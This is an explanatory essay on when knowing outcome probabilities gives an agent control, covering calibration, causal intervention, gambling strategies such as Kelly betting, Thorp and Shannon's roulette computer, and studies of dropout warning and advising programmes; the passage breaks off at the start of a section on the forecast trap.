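# When does knowing outcome probabilities give an agent practical control over outcomes?

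## What is the difference between predicting an outcome and controlling it?

Predicting an outcome means judging how likely it is, while controlling it means being able to make it more or less likely by choosing what to do. The two abilities often occur together, so they are easy to confuse. An engineer who can forecast how an engine will behave, for example, can usually adjust it too. But meteorologists can accurately estimate the chance of rain tomorrow without being able to change it.

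Probability theory deals with the odds of an outcome, causal inference distinguishes causes from correlations, and control theory deals with engineering systems that hold to a target, such as cruise control in a car. Together, these fields suggest that to control an outcome, an agent (any person, organisation or machine that chooses among actions) needs four things besides accurate odds: a cause it can act on, enough strength to act, current information about the situation, and enough computation to choose well.

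### Probabilities and the information behind them

An outcome probability is how likely a result is given the information the agent has. Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it with a hand. Heads has probability 1/2 for the onlookers and 1 or 0 for anyone who peeked. More information removes this kind of uncertainty. Other uncertainty may remain however much anyone learns. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing in the present determines when a radioactive atom will decay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives both kinds of uncertainty as reasons why a cause such as smoking is followed by lung cancer in some people and not in others. People differ in their genes and their exposure to asbestos, which better data could reveal, and some of the variation may come from indeterminism. In many practical cases, the missing information exists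 but nobody can collect it. The best-known examples are chaotic systems, in which tiny differences in the starting condition grow exponentially.

Removing uncertainty about an outcome doesn't give an agent control over it. Someone who peeks at a covered coin learns which side is up but doesn't change it. A cheat who swaps a fair die for a loaded one changes the odds, even though each throw is still uncertain.

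One rainy day cannot refute a 10% forecast, so forecasters check their probabilities over many forecasts. A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) takes all the days when the forecast probability of rain was near some value, say 30%, and compares that value with the share of those days on which it rained. Good modern forecasts do well on this test. *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities* (Hamill, 2026) describes a small neural network that turns hourly rain forecasts into forecasts for six-hour periods. When it gives a 90% chance of rain, rain follows about 90% of the time. When a simpler method that treats the six hours as independent gives a 90% chance, rain follows only about 77% of the time (for at least 0.25 mm of rain, 12 hours ahead), because the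 method doesn't account for the fact that wet hours tend to come in runs.

Forecasts can be calibrated without being very informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is calibrated, as Dawid points out. Suppose another forecaster announces 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30). These forecasts are also calibrated, but they are far more useful for deciding what to wear. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) models a forecaster who can give coarser forecasts than their private knowledge allows and still pass the calibration test, so that the listener takes the forecasts at face value.

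Dawid was also wary of the idea of a "true" probability of rain on a given day. An earlier proposal had defined it as the frequency of rain on all days identical in every relevant respect, but Dawid doubted that anyone could identify such days, or that two forecasters would choose the same ones. Knowing the odds therefore means having calibrated forecasts that make good use of the available information.

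### State, policy and feedback

Controlling a system usually takes a series of actions, and control theory describes how an agent chooses them in terms of states and policies. A system's state is its present condition, which together with later inputs determines what it does next. *State-space Models* (Frazzoli, 2011), a set of MIT lecture slides, describes the state as a summary of the system's whole past for predicting its future. A car's position and velocity together come much closer to describing its state than position alone, because two cars at the same spot may be travelling at different speeds. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each situation, such as "carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%".

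Open-loop control means following a fixed plan without observing the current state. The textbook *Introduction to Control Systems* gives the example of an electric toaster, whose timer runs for the same two minutes whether the bread is fresh or frozen. Feedback, or closed-loop control, means observing the state repeatedly and adjusting each action to it. The textbook's example is a driver who watches where the car is on the road and corrects the steering.

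FBSwiki's *Introduction*, an online companion to a course text on feedback, divides a feedback loop into sensing, computation and actuation, and names robustness to uncertainty as a main benefit. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees after someone opens a window, although its designer knew nothing about the window, whereas a heater on a timer lets the room go cold. But feedback can also carry sensor noise into the system, and it can make a stable system unstable, as when someone adjusting a slow shower keeps overshooting the right temperature.

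### Seeing and doing

When air pressure drops, a barometer's needle falls and a storm often follows. Let Y be the storm and X the falling needle. P(Y) is the probability of a storm on a day when nothing else is known, say 10%. P(Y | X), the probability of a storm after someone sees the needle fall, is much higher, say 60%. An intervention, written do(a), sets something's value through an action a rather than observing it, and P(Y | do(a)) is the probability of the outcome after the agent takes that action. If a is pushing the needle down by hand, P(Y | do(a)) is still 10%. Holding the needle up while a storm approaches doesn't prevent the storm either, because the pressure outside is still low.

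Researchers in causal inference draw such cases as diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here one arrow runs from the pressure to the needle and another from the pressure to the storm. Someone who looks at the needle learns about the pressure, and through it about the storm. But moving the needle by hand cuts the arrow leading into it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so its position is no longer evidence about the pressure.

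The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* gives the example of Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days and cannot tell when. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days each has probability 0.1. She therefore gets a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and 12% of the days when she doesn't. A forecaster who watched her breakfast and used those figures would be well calibrated. But if Cheryl decides for herself whether to eat a banana, her chance of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 either way, so giving up bananas would not prevent any migraines.

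The entry also points out that if Cheryl knows she is choosing deliberately, she should not expect the diary's 65% to apply to her, because that figure comes from days when the deficiency was influencing her breakfast. For her, the ordinary conditional probability would equal the interventional one. Decision theorists disagree about whether deliberating agents can always see themselves this way, but on either view she should use 0.26.

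Business records can mislead in the same way as the diary. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie describe a shop manager who wants to know how doubling the price of toothpaste would affect sales of dental floss. Past prices may have been high because of shortages, when every other shop charged more too. If the manager alone raises the price in a normal market, customers have the option of buying toothpaste for less elsewhere, so more of the same records will not correct the forecast.

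An agent can know every probability exactly and still not know whether changing one variable would change another. Suppose that X, Y and Z are all correlated, and that the correlation between X and Z vanishes once the agent takes Y into account. Three causal arrangements fit this pattern equally well: X causes Y and Y causes Z; Z causes Y and Y causes X; or Y causes both X and Z. Changing X would change Z only in the first arrangement.

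The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem of Judea Pearl's that, with extra assumptions, probabilities determine the causal structure. The agent must know the order of events in time, there must be no hidden common causes, and some technical conditions must hold. Where those assumptions are doubtful, the agent can test the causal link directly by setting X with the roll of a die, so that nothing else influences it, and seeing whether Z follows.

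Knowing the causes may still not be enough to control an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories that treat causes as means of changing their effects. A long-standing difficulty for these theories is that humans cannot manipulate many causes, such as the moon's gravity, which moves the tides. Similarly, a Roman with a perfect theory of volcanoes could have left Pompeii before Vesuvius destroyed it, but could not have stopped the eruption.

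### Influence, control and a measure of control

An agent has influence over an outcome when the outcome depends on what the agent does, whether or not the agent can foresee how. It has control when it can reliably make an outcome of its choice more likely. For example, whether a door with a four-digit keypad opens depends entirely on which keys a visitor presses, so the visitor has a lot of influence. But a visitor who does not know the code and has only one attempt has almost no control, because all 10,000 possible codes are equally likely to be right.

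A simple measure of control is the gap between the highest and the lowest probability of the outcome that the agent's known options can produce:

control over Y = max P(Y | do(a)) − min P(Y | do(a))

The variable a ranges over the options the agent knows it has, and the probabilities are based on the agent's information. The gap runs from 0 to 1. For the visitor it is 0.0001, since pressing nothing gives a probability of 0 and any guess gives 1 in 10,000. For someone who knows the code it is 1. With bananas as her only option, Cheryl's gap for migraines is 0, although her diary shows a difference of 53 percentage points.

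The options should include policies as well as single acts. If the keypad allows unlimited attempts, the visitor can try the codes in order and stop when the door opens. At five seconds a code, this takes less than 14 hours, and the gap rises to 1 for a visitor willing to keep going that long. The first guess is no more likely to be right than before, but the visitor can now act repeatedly and observe the result.

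The measure is crude because it treats the power to prevent an outcome the same as the power to achieve it. For example, a passenger who could grab the steering wheel can lower the probability of a safe arrival from nearly 1 to nearly 0, but may be unable to raise it. For an agent with a goal, it is often more useful to measure how far the agent can raise the probability above what it would be if it did nothing. The measure also leaves out the drawbacks of each option, which an agent has to consider when deciding what to do.

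### The umbrella and the rain dance

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. One person sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. Another faces a drought and must decide whether to invest in a rain dance. The first person needs only a forecast, but the second needs to know whether rain dances cause rain.

Write π for the payoff, X₀ for the decision and Y for the outcome. The effect of a small change in the decision on the payoff then splits in two:

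dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The prediction term, ∂π/∂X₀, is the decision's direct effect on the payoff, with the outcome Y held fixed. An umbrella is useful in rain and a nuisance in sunshine, so estimating this term requires a forecast of Y. The causation term, (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀), multiplies how much the outcome affects the payoff by how much the decision changes the outcome. Carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather, so its causation term is zero. A rain dance keeps nobody dry, so its prediction term is zero and its value depends entirely on whether it brings rain.

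Suppose the chance of rain is 70%, and the commuter rates the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella at 2 units and of getting wet at 10. Leaving the umbrella at home means an average inconvenience of 0.7 × 10 = 7 units. Taking it means 2, assuming it keeps the commuter dry, which is 5 less. The umbrella is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is above 2/10, or 20%.

Suppose a farmer in the same district values rain at 10 units and the dancers charge 2. The fee makes the farmer's prediction term a fixed cost instead of zero, but the fee is the same whether or not it rains, so the term still requires no forecast. The dance is worth paying for only if it raises the chance of rain by more than 20 percentage points, which here means from 70% to above 90%. The commuter and the farmer both use the ratio 2/10 as a threshold, but the commuter compares it with P(rain), while the farmer compares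 it with P(rain | do(dance)) − P(rain | do(no dance)). The farmer could not learn the size of that difference even from years of perfectly calibrated forecasts.

The commuter has no control over the rain but has a control of 0.7 over getting wet, because the probability of getting wet is 0.7 without the umbrella and 0 with it. Asking how much control an agent has therefore makes little sense without specifying the outcome.

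Kleinberg and colleagues studied a high-stakes decision of the umbrella kind, which is whether to replace a patient's hip or knee under Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for a patient who will soon die of something else. Of 98,090 patients in their sample who had the surgery in 2010, 4.2% died between one and twelve months afterwards. The researchers trained a model on two thirds of the records and tested it on the rest. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk, 24% died in that period. The researchers estimate that giving those patients' places to eligible people of ordinary risk would avert 10,512 futile operations a year across Medicare, but would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself may have caused some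 of them, and such deaths belong in the causation term.

Someone planning an outdoor wedding could use a 70% chance of rain in three ways. She could adapt to the outcome by hiring a marquee, which limits the damage if it rains. She could choose which risk to take. If a town an hour away has a 20% chance of rain, moving the wedding there lowers the chance that it gets rained on by 50 percentage points, without changing the weather in either place. Or she could try to change the outcome itself, but the forecast doesn't help with that unless she also knows of some action a for which P(rain | do(a)) is lower than 70%.

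## What can an agent achieve when it knows the odds but cannot change them?

A roulette player knows the exact probability of red but cannot change it. The player can still choose how much to bet and when to stop, and these choices affect how much the player wins or loses.

### Fair bets and the fixed average

*Random walks and electric networks* (Doyle and Snell, 2000) describes a game in which Peter and Paul match pennies. In each round Peter wins a penny with probability 1/2 and otherwise loses one, so his average fortune after the next round equals what he has now. Mathematicians call such a fortune a martingale. The optional stopping theorem implies that if the bets are fair and the players' funds are limited, Peter's average final fortune equals his starting fortune, whatever rule he uses to decide when to quit and however he varies his stakes. His strategy can still change the spread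 of his results.

The theorem makes some probabilities easy to find. Suppose the players have 5 pennies between them, Peter has 2, and they play until one of them has everything. Peter ends with either 5 pennies or none, and the average number he ends with must be 2, so his chance of winning is 2/5.

By the same theorem, doubling the stake after each loss doesn't beat a fair game. A gambler with 1,023 dollars who starts with a one-dollar bet can afford ten losses in a row (1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023). She has a 1,023/1,024 chance of winning one of these bets and stopping one dollar ahead. Otherwise she loses all 1,023 dollars. Doubling replaces an even gamble with a nearly certain small win and a rare large loss, but her average gain is still exactly zero.

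The theorem can fail if Peter may go into debt without limit and play for as long as he likes. He can then start with nothing and stop when he is one penny ahead. He is certain to get there eventually, so his average final fortune is 1, not 0. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) gives several conditions, any one of which restores the theorem. The simplest is a maximum number of bets, which every gambler faces because lifetimes are finite. Doyle and Snell also rule out foresight, since a player who knew the coming results could quit at the end of a winning streak.

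### Bold and timid play

Casino bets favor the house. An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, 18 of them red, so a bet on red wins with probability 18/38, or 47.4%. The bet pays even money, so it loses an average of 5.3 cents per dollar staked. Suppose a gambler has 20 dollars and wants 40. She could play boldly, by staking all 20 on one spin, or timidly, by betting one dollar at a time until she has 40 dollars or nothing.

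Bold play succeeds 47.4% of the time. For timid play, Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, derives the chance of reaching a target a from a starting fortune x, where p is the chance of winning a bet and q = 1 − p:

P(success) = ((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1)

With x = 20, a = 40 and q/p = 20/18, this comes to 10.8%. Timid play does so badly because the gambler bets far more money at the casino's odds. On average, it takes about 298 spins, so the gambler stakes about 298 dollars and loses 5.3% of that, or nearly 16 dollars. The bold gambler stakes 20 dollars and loses about one dollar on average.

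The same reasoning limits the chance of success under any strategy. A gambler who stops at 40 dollars or at zero has an average final fortune of 40 × P(success). Since every bet loses money on average, this must be below the starting 20 dollars, so the chance of success must be below 50%. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved a stronger result: no strategy made up of unfair even-money bets does better than bold play. The proof Siegrist presents tests single bets. Let V(x) be the chance of success under bold play from fortune x. If pV(x + y) + qV(x − y) ≤ V(x) for every fortune x and every permitted stake y, then making one different bet and returning to bold play never helps, so no sequence of different bets helps either.

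The result depends on which bets the casino allows. If it also accepted bets of any size on single numbers, which pay 35 to 1, the gambler could raise her chance to about 48%, because she would usually reach her target after staking less money in total. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* shows that a limit on stakes can also change the best strategy. But none of these variations raises her chance to 50%. By the measure introduced earlier, a gambler who can bet only on red has no control over the wheel but a control of 0.474 over doubling her money, since she can also refuse to play.

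When the odds favour the gambler, small bets become the better choice. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry*, consider a gambler who wins each even-money bet with probability 60% and wants to turn 100 dollars into 200. Betting all 100 dollars at once succeeds 60% of the time. Staking about 10% of her current fortune each time succeeds 99.99% of the time and takes about 45 rounds on average. One-dollar bets are safer still, but they take about 500 rounds. If she has a deadline, the best stake depends on her fortune and the number of rounds left. Ekhad and Zeilberger calculate the best stake for the last round first, then for the one before it, and so on back to the start.

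### How much to stake when the odds are good

A gambler with favourable odds and no fixed target needs another way to choose a stake. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, looked at how fast a gambler's money grows if she stakes the same fraction f of it on every bet. At even odds, each win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets, the growth rate in doublings per bet approaches

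G = p log₂(1 + f) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − f)

The growth rate G is highest when f = 2p − 1. With a 60% chance of winning, she should stake 20% of her wealth each time, which gives G = 0.6 log₂ 1.2 + 0.4 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.029. Her money then doubles about every 34 bets. Because the logarithm is to base 2, growth is also measured in bits, and one bit of growth is one doubling.

The table shows what happens to 25 dollars over 300 such bets. The median is the result that half of all gamblers would reach or exceed.

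| Share of wealth staked | Growth per bet (bits) | Median final wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.022 | $2,280 | $9,500 |
| 20% | 0.029 | $10,500 | $3.2 million |
| 40% | −0.004 | $12 | $266 billion |
| 100% | −∞ | $0 | $14 trillion trillion |

When a coin favours the gambler, staking a larger fraction of her money on each toss always raises the average wealth across gamblers, because a tiny number of very lucky ones become extremely rich. But the typical gambler loses money if she stakes 40% each time, and a single loss ruins her if she stakes everything. Kelly showed that someone who stakes the optimal fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

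This argument applies only when the gambler can make many bets and reinvest the winnings. Kelly's counterexample is a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should make the bet with the highest average return. Kelly also accepted that when the number of bets is fixed in advance, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

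People who know the odds can still bet badly. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, $25 each to bet on a simulated coin for half an hour. The instructions stated in bold that heads had a 60% chance. Winnings were capped at $250, and in the researchers' simulations, a player who bet a constant 10% to 20% of their money on heads reached the cap about 95% of the time. Only 21% of the actual players reached it, and 28% went bust. Eighteen people bet everything on a single flip, and 41 bet on tails at least once. Doubt about the coin doesn't seem to explain these results, since 75% of those who answered a question about it afterwards said they believed heads had a 60% chance.

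In the AI test *KellyBench* (2026), language models managed a betting fund through the 2023/24 English Premier League football season, using real market odds. Every model lost money on average, and the best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. Poor forecasts may explain some of the losses, because the models, unlike the coin-flippers, had to estimate the probabilities themselves. Developers have since released stronger models.

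### What a tip is worth

Kelly was mainly interested in the value of information. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before the bookmakers stop taking bets. The teams are equally matched and the bets pay even money, so without the wire the gambler's best growth rate is zero. If the wire is always right, she can stake everything and double her money each time, a growth of one bit per bet. If it is right only 60% of the time, her best growth rate is 0.029 bits per bet, the same as for betting on a 60% coin.

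These figures match the mutual information between the tip and the result, which is the average uncertainty the tip removes. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits. An even contest has an entropy of 1 bit and a 60:40 contest has about 0.971, so the tip removes about 0.029 bits on average. Kelly proved that, in general, a tip raises the gambler's best growth rate by exactly its mutual information with the outcome when the bookmaker takes no cut. With a cut, the formula is more complicated. *On Directed Information and Gambling* (2008) extends the result to tips that arrive one after another over a series of races. Similar measures are used to value information about the state of a system that an agent is trying to control.

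The wire does not affect the games. Each team still wins half the time, and the gambler profits only because she can adjust her bets based on what she hears.

### Near-certainty from repetition and pooling

An agent that cannot improve its chance on a single attempt may be able to make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 5%, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is 0.95^n. Fourteen attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, and 59 give 95%. An agent that can make 59 attempts can therefore raise its chance of at least one success from 0, if it makes none, to 95%.

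The calculation doesn't help someone who has only one try. It also doesn't hold if the attempts share a cause of failure. Suppose a chemist thinks a new method has a 5% chance of working, but it either works every time or never works. If her first attempt fails, the other 58 will too, so her overall chance stays at 5%. A failure can also end the project. If each failure has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance of ever succeeding is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02), or about 72%, even with no limit on the number of attempts.

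An agent that pools many chance events can predict their total even when it cannot predict each one. The mathematician John Kerrich tossed a coin 10,000 times and got 5,067 heads (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023, *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*). He could not have predicted any single toss, but he could have been confident that the number of heads would be close to 5,000.

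A casino makes money this way. It has a 47.4% chance of losing a one-dollar bet on red, but over 10,000 such bets on separate spins, its average profit is 10,000 × 2/38, or about 526 dollars. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is about 1 dollar for one bet and √10,000 = 100 dollars for the total. The casino's profit will be between about 330 and 722 dollars 95% of the time, and its chance of losing money is about one in 15 million. A loss becomes this unlikely because the average profit grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

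If all 10,000 customers bet on red on the same spin, the casino no longer benefits from pooling their bets. It either wins or loses 10,000 dollars, with a 47.4% chance of losing. The casino also needs enough money to survive a bad start. If it opened with 10 dollars and took an endless stream of one-dollar bets on red, it would have a 35% chance of going broke at some point, which is (18/20)^10. With 100 dollars, the chance would be about 1 in 38,000.

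### Predicting roulette from the motion of the ball

A coin toss can be fair and still slightly predictable to someone who sees how it starts. Bartoš and colleagues recorded 350,757 tosses by 48 people. The coins came up heads 50.0% of the time but landed on the side that had faced up at the start 50.8% of the time, probably because people make coins wobble in the air. The effect varied between people and shrank with practice. The researchers estimate that someone who sees the starting side could make about $19 on average from 1,000 one-dollar bets at even odds.

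Roulette players can see more of the game's state before they bet, because many casinos take bets while the ball is circling. The mathematician Edward Thorp thought of exploiting this in 1955, and built a computer to do it in 1960 and 1961 with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. *The Invention of the First Wearable Computer* (Thorp, 1998) describes how they bought a casino wheel for 1,500 dollars and practised timing the ball with a switch until their typical error fell from about 0.03 to 0.01 seconds.

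Thorp and Shannon's finished roulette computer was the size of a cigarette pack. The wearer timed the wheel and the ball with switches under the big toes, and the bettor heard a tone through an earpiece indicating one of eight sections of the wheel. They could make a profit if the standard deviation of their prediction errors was below about 16 pockets. They got it down to about 10, which gave an expected gain of about 44% on each bet. They spread each bet over a whole section because Shannon had pointed Thorp to Kelly's paper, and under Kelly's method it is worth giving up a little average profit for a large reduction in risk. In Las Vegas in the summer of 1961, the computer worked well with ten-cent chips, but the hair-thin wires to the earpiece kept breaking, and they never bet seriously.

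Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, give a simple model of the physics. The ball rolls around the sloping outer track and slows at a roughly constant rate. It leaves the rim when its angular speed falls to √((g/r) tan α), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, r the radius of the track and α its slope. On a level wheel this critical speed is the same on every spin, so a measurement of the ball's speed and deceleration gives the time at which it will leave:

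time left on the rim = (current speed − critical speed) / deceleration

The ball then spirals down for a short, nearly fixed time until it hits one of the metal deflectors. Because the wheel slows very gradually, the model can also predict which pocket will be below the ball at that moment. Small and Tse treated the ball's bounces after it hits the deflector as random.

Small and Tse tested the model on a European wheel, which has 37 pockets and gives a random bet an average return of −2.7%. When they timed the wheel and ball by hand, they predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 spins, equivalent to a return of +18%, though 22 spins are too few to rule out luck. They also filmed 700 spins with a camera above the wheel. The ball landed in the predicted pocket more often than chance would explain, and less often in a pocket about a quarter of the wheel before it. But for 30 of the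 37 pockets, the results stayed within the range expected 90% of the time from chance alone. They concluded that prediction is possible but that the margin for profit is slim, and that small changes to the wheel or to how the croupier spins the ball could reduce it.

The roulette computer doesn't affect where the ball lands, and over many spins each number still comes up about equally often. The bettor gains by choosing each spin's bet based on the ball's motion, which must be measured while bets are still open. Nevada banned such devices in 1985, but Thorp had recognised from the start that casinos could defend themselves more simply by refusing all bets once the ball was moving.

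## Why do accurate forecasts often fail to improve outcomes?

Thorp's roulette computer was useful because the bettor could act on a prediction by choosing where to put the chips. A school that learns a student will probably drop out has a harder task, because it wants to prevent the predicted outcome. Besides the forecast, it needs to know what would keep this particular student in school and have the staff and money to provide it.

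### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Since 2012, Wisconsin's education department has given schools an estimate of each student's chance of finishing high school on time. Its Dropout Early Warning System calculates the estimate from more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, family income and school size, and labels every student low, moderate or high risk. About 11% of students are labelled high risk. The department recommends that schools attend to these students first, but the help they get, such as tutoring or counselling, varies by school.

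*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts for about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they graduated on time. About 97% of students labeled low-risk did, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and just under 70% of those labeled high-risk. The statewide rate is about 90%.

The scores behind the labels underestimated students' chances of graduating. They still put students in roughly the right order for help, because students with higher scores graduated more often, but the size of the error differed between groups. Among students with an 80% chance of graduating, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students had scores closer to 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have helped these White students first, although both groups had the same chance of graduating.

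These figures don't show whether the warnings helped anyone. Students labeled high-risk graduate less often than others, but they were more likely to drop out even before they got the label. Perdomo and colleagues therefore used regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. The system labels students high-risk if they score below about 0.755. A student who scores 0.754 is almost the same as one who scores 0.756, and small accidents in the data determine which of them gets the label. If graduation rates jump at the cut-off, the label is the likely reason.

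The researchers fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side of the cut-off, using 1,888 students who scored within 0.01 of it, and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off. Students just inside the high-risk group had a graduation rate 4.8 percentage points higher than those just outside it. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6 points, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or slight harm. The same comparison between the low-risk and moderate-risk labels gave a gain of 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

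A true gain of 5 points would be worth having, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. If the graduation rate rose that much among the 11% of students labeled high-risk, the statewide rate would rise by about half a point, or roughly 350 extra graduates in each year group of 65,000. But the method measures the effect only for students near the cutoff for the label, and those at the greatest risk may respond differently.

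The analysis covered only districts that logged on at least once a year, so schools were not simply ignoring the system. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may lack the guidance and resources to act effectively on a warning. They also describe a trial in which the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but suspensions and low grades did not differ.

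### One programme at eleven universities

In 2016, eleven large public universities in the US began a much bigger trial of a programme called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success, or MAAPS. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports the results after six years. The researchers randomly assigned 10,946 students who came from low-income families, or whose parents had not been to college, to either the programme or the usual advice. Students in the programme got an adviser who usually had no more than 150 students. The adviser helped them plan their degree, received alerts when a student went off track, and was supposed to step in early.

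Across the eleven universities, the programme made no difference, with 70% of the students in each group graduating within six years. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helped fund the trial, judged it well conducted, noting that only 4% of students were missing from the results. But at Georgia State University, which had developed the programme, 68% of the students who took part graduated, compared with 61% of the others (p = 0.018). By the measure introduced earlier, the programme gave Georgia State a control of about 0.07 over whether a student graduated.

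Luck could explain that result. If the programme did nothing anywhere, the chance that at least one of eleven universities would show a difference this significant is about 18% (1 − 0.982¹¹). But Georgia State was also where the programme had the best chance of working. It was the only university to run the programme for six years instead of three. It already had a central advising office, so the programme's advisers could be their students' only advisers. At eight of the other universities, students also had an adviser in their own department, and many preferred that adviser.

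The other universities had further trouble delivering the programme. A few had no working alert system for the first half of the trial, and at some others advisers had to search the data to find students in difficulty. Six universities lost staff, which pushed caseloads far above 150. At four of the eleven universities, between a third and a half of the students in the programme had not met their adviser in person by the end of the second year. Advisers at Georgia State didn't contact their students more often than advisers elsewhere, but Rossman and colleagues single out the quality of the university's alerts and of the support it could offer.

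The trial tested the advisers, plans and alerts together, so it cannot show how much the forecasts contributed. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined what Georgia State's advisers added. Over four years, five advisers held 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave in each. If the advisers had used only information available to an algorithm, such as school grades and family finances, students with similar records should have done equally well later whether or not they got a particular kind of help. The researchers found a difference for five kinds of help, and they estimate that about two in three of the advisers' actions were plausibly based on something the algorithm could not have known.

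That estimate is a rough upper limit, because effective help would produce the same pattern even if advisers gave it out at random. The advisers' notes support it, though, since they include money problems, career plans and family circumstances that came up in conversation. Advisers could see from an alert whom to call, but they often had to talk to the student to find out what was wrong.

Staff also have to be willing to use a system's output. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers got a tool that estimated which job programme would help each client most. These estimates were better information than a risk score because they concerned the effects of actions, but the caseworkers largely ignored them.

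### Knowing the outcome or knowing what is wrong

*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple model to show that even a perfect forecast can be a poor guide to action. In the model, each person has hidden states, such as whether a student understands calculus, that determine an outcome, such as whether the student returns for a second year. A planner can take a limited number of measurements to learn about these states, and can then spend resources on an action that changes one of them. The planner already knows how the states cause the outcome, so the only difficulty is finding out what each person needs.

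Suppose students return to college only if they have both the maths their course requires and enough time to study. 25% of students lack the maths and 25% lack the time, independently, so 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% would return without help. For each student, the college can pay for either tutoring, which teaches the maths, or a grant, which lets the student work fewer hours. A returning student is worth 1, and tutoring and the grant each cost 0.5.

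With a perfect forecast, the college knows which 43.75% of students will leave, but not what each one lacks. Of all students, 18.75% lack only the maths, 18.75% lack only the time and 6.25% lack both. Tutoring one of the students who will leave works only if maths is the one thing missing, which has a probability of 18.75/43.75, or about 43%. The average benefit of 0.43 is less than the cost of 0.5, and the same is true of a grant. The college does best to help nobody, so the perfect forecast is worth 0.

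A maths test is more useful. Of the 25% of students who fail it, 75% have enough time and will return after tutoring. Tutoring those who fail therefore yields an average gain of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 each, or 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 per student in the college. Students who pass get nothing, since a grant would make a difference to only 25% of them.

Finding out whether a student lacks only time would be even better. A grant always works for the 18.75% of students in this position, so the gain is 0.1875 × 0.5, or about 0.094 per student. Liu and colleagues call this a pivotal measurement because it identifies a state that decides the outcome on its own. The table compares the options and adds the case where an action costs only 0.2.

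| What the college learns about each student | Share of outcomes it can predict correctly | Value if an action costs 0.5 | Value if an action costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the student will return | 100% | 0 | 0.100 |
| Whether the student has the maths | 81% | 0.0625 | 0.175 |
| Whether time is the only thing missing | 75% | 0.094 | 0.175 |
| Both states | 100% | 0.1875 | 0.300 |

Among the three single measurements, the one that predicts best is the least useful for choosing an action, whichever price the college pays.

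Liu and colleagues prove that, when the states and the outcome are all yes-or-no, a perfect forecast is the best single thing to learn only if one action secures the good outcome whatever is wrong. Suppose tutoring is the best response to a bad forecast but doesn't work for every student who receives such a forecast. A test that identified only the students for whom tutoring works would help just as many students and waste less money. The commuter's umbrella meets the theorem's condition because it works whatever causes the rain.

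Doctors use pivotal measurements when they look for telltale symptoms. A cough may have many causes, but the bull's-eye rash that often follows a tick bite points to Lyme disease and so to a particular treatment.

Forecasts of outcomes can still be useful to colleges. In the example, the perfect forecast is worth 0 on its own, but combined with the maths test it is worth 0.094 + 0.0625, or about 0.156 per student, compared with 0.0625 for the test alone. A student who passes the test but is forecast to leave must lack time, so a grant is certain to work. A student who fails the test should get tutoring, as before. The college could also save money by testing only the students forecast to leave. Similarly, Georgia State's advisers called in students after an alert and then asked what was wrong.

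### The forecast trap

In the college example, a forecast is at worst useless. But *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) gives examples in which a manager who picks the model with the best forecasts ends up worse off than with one that forecasts poorly.

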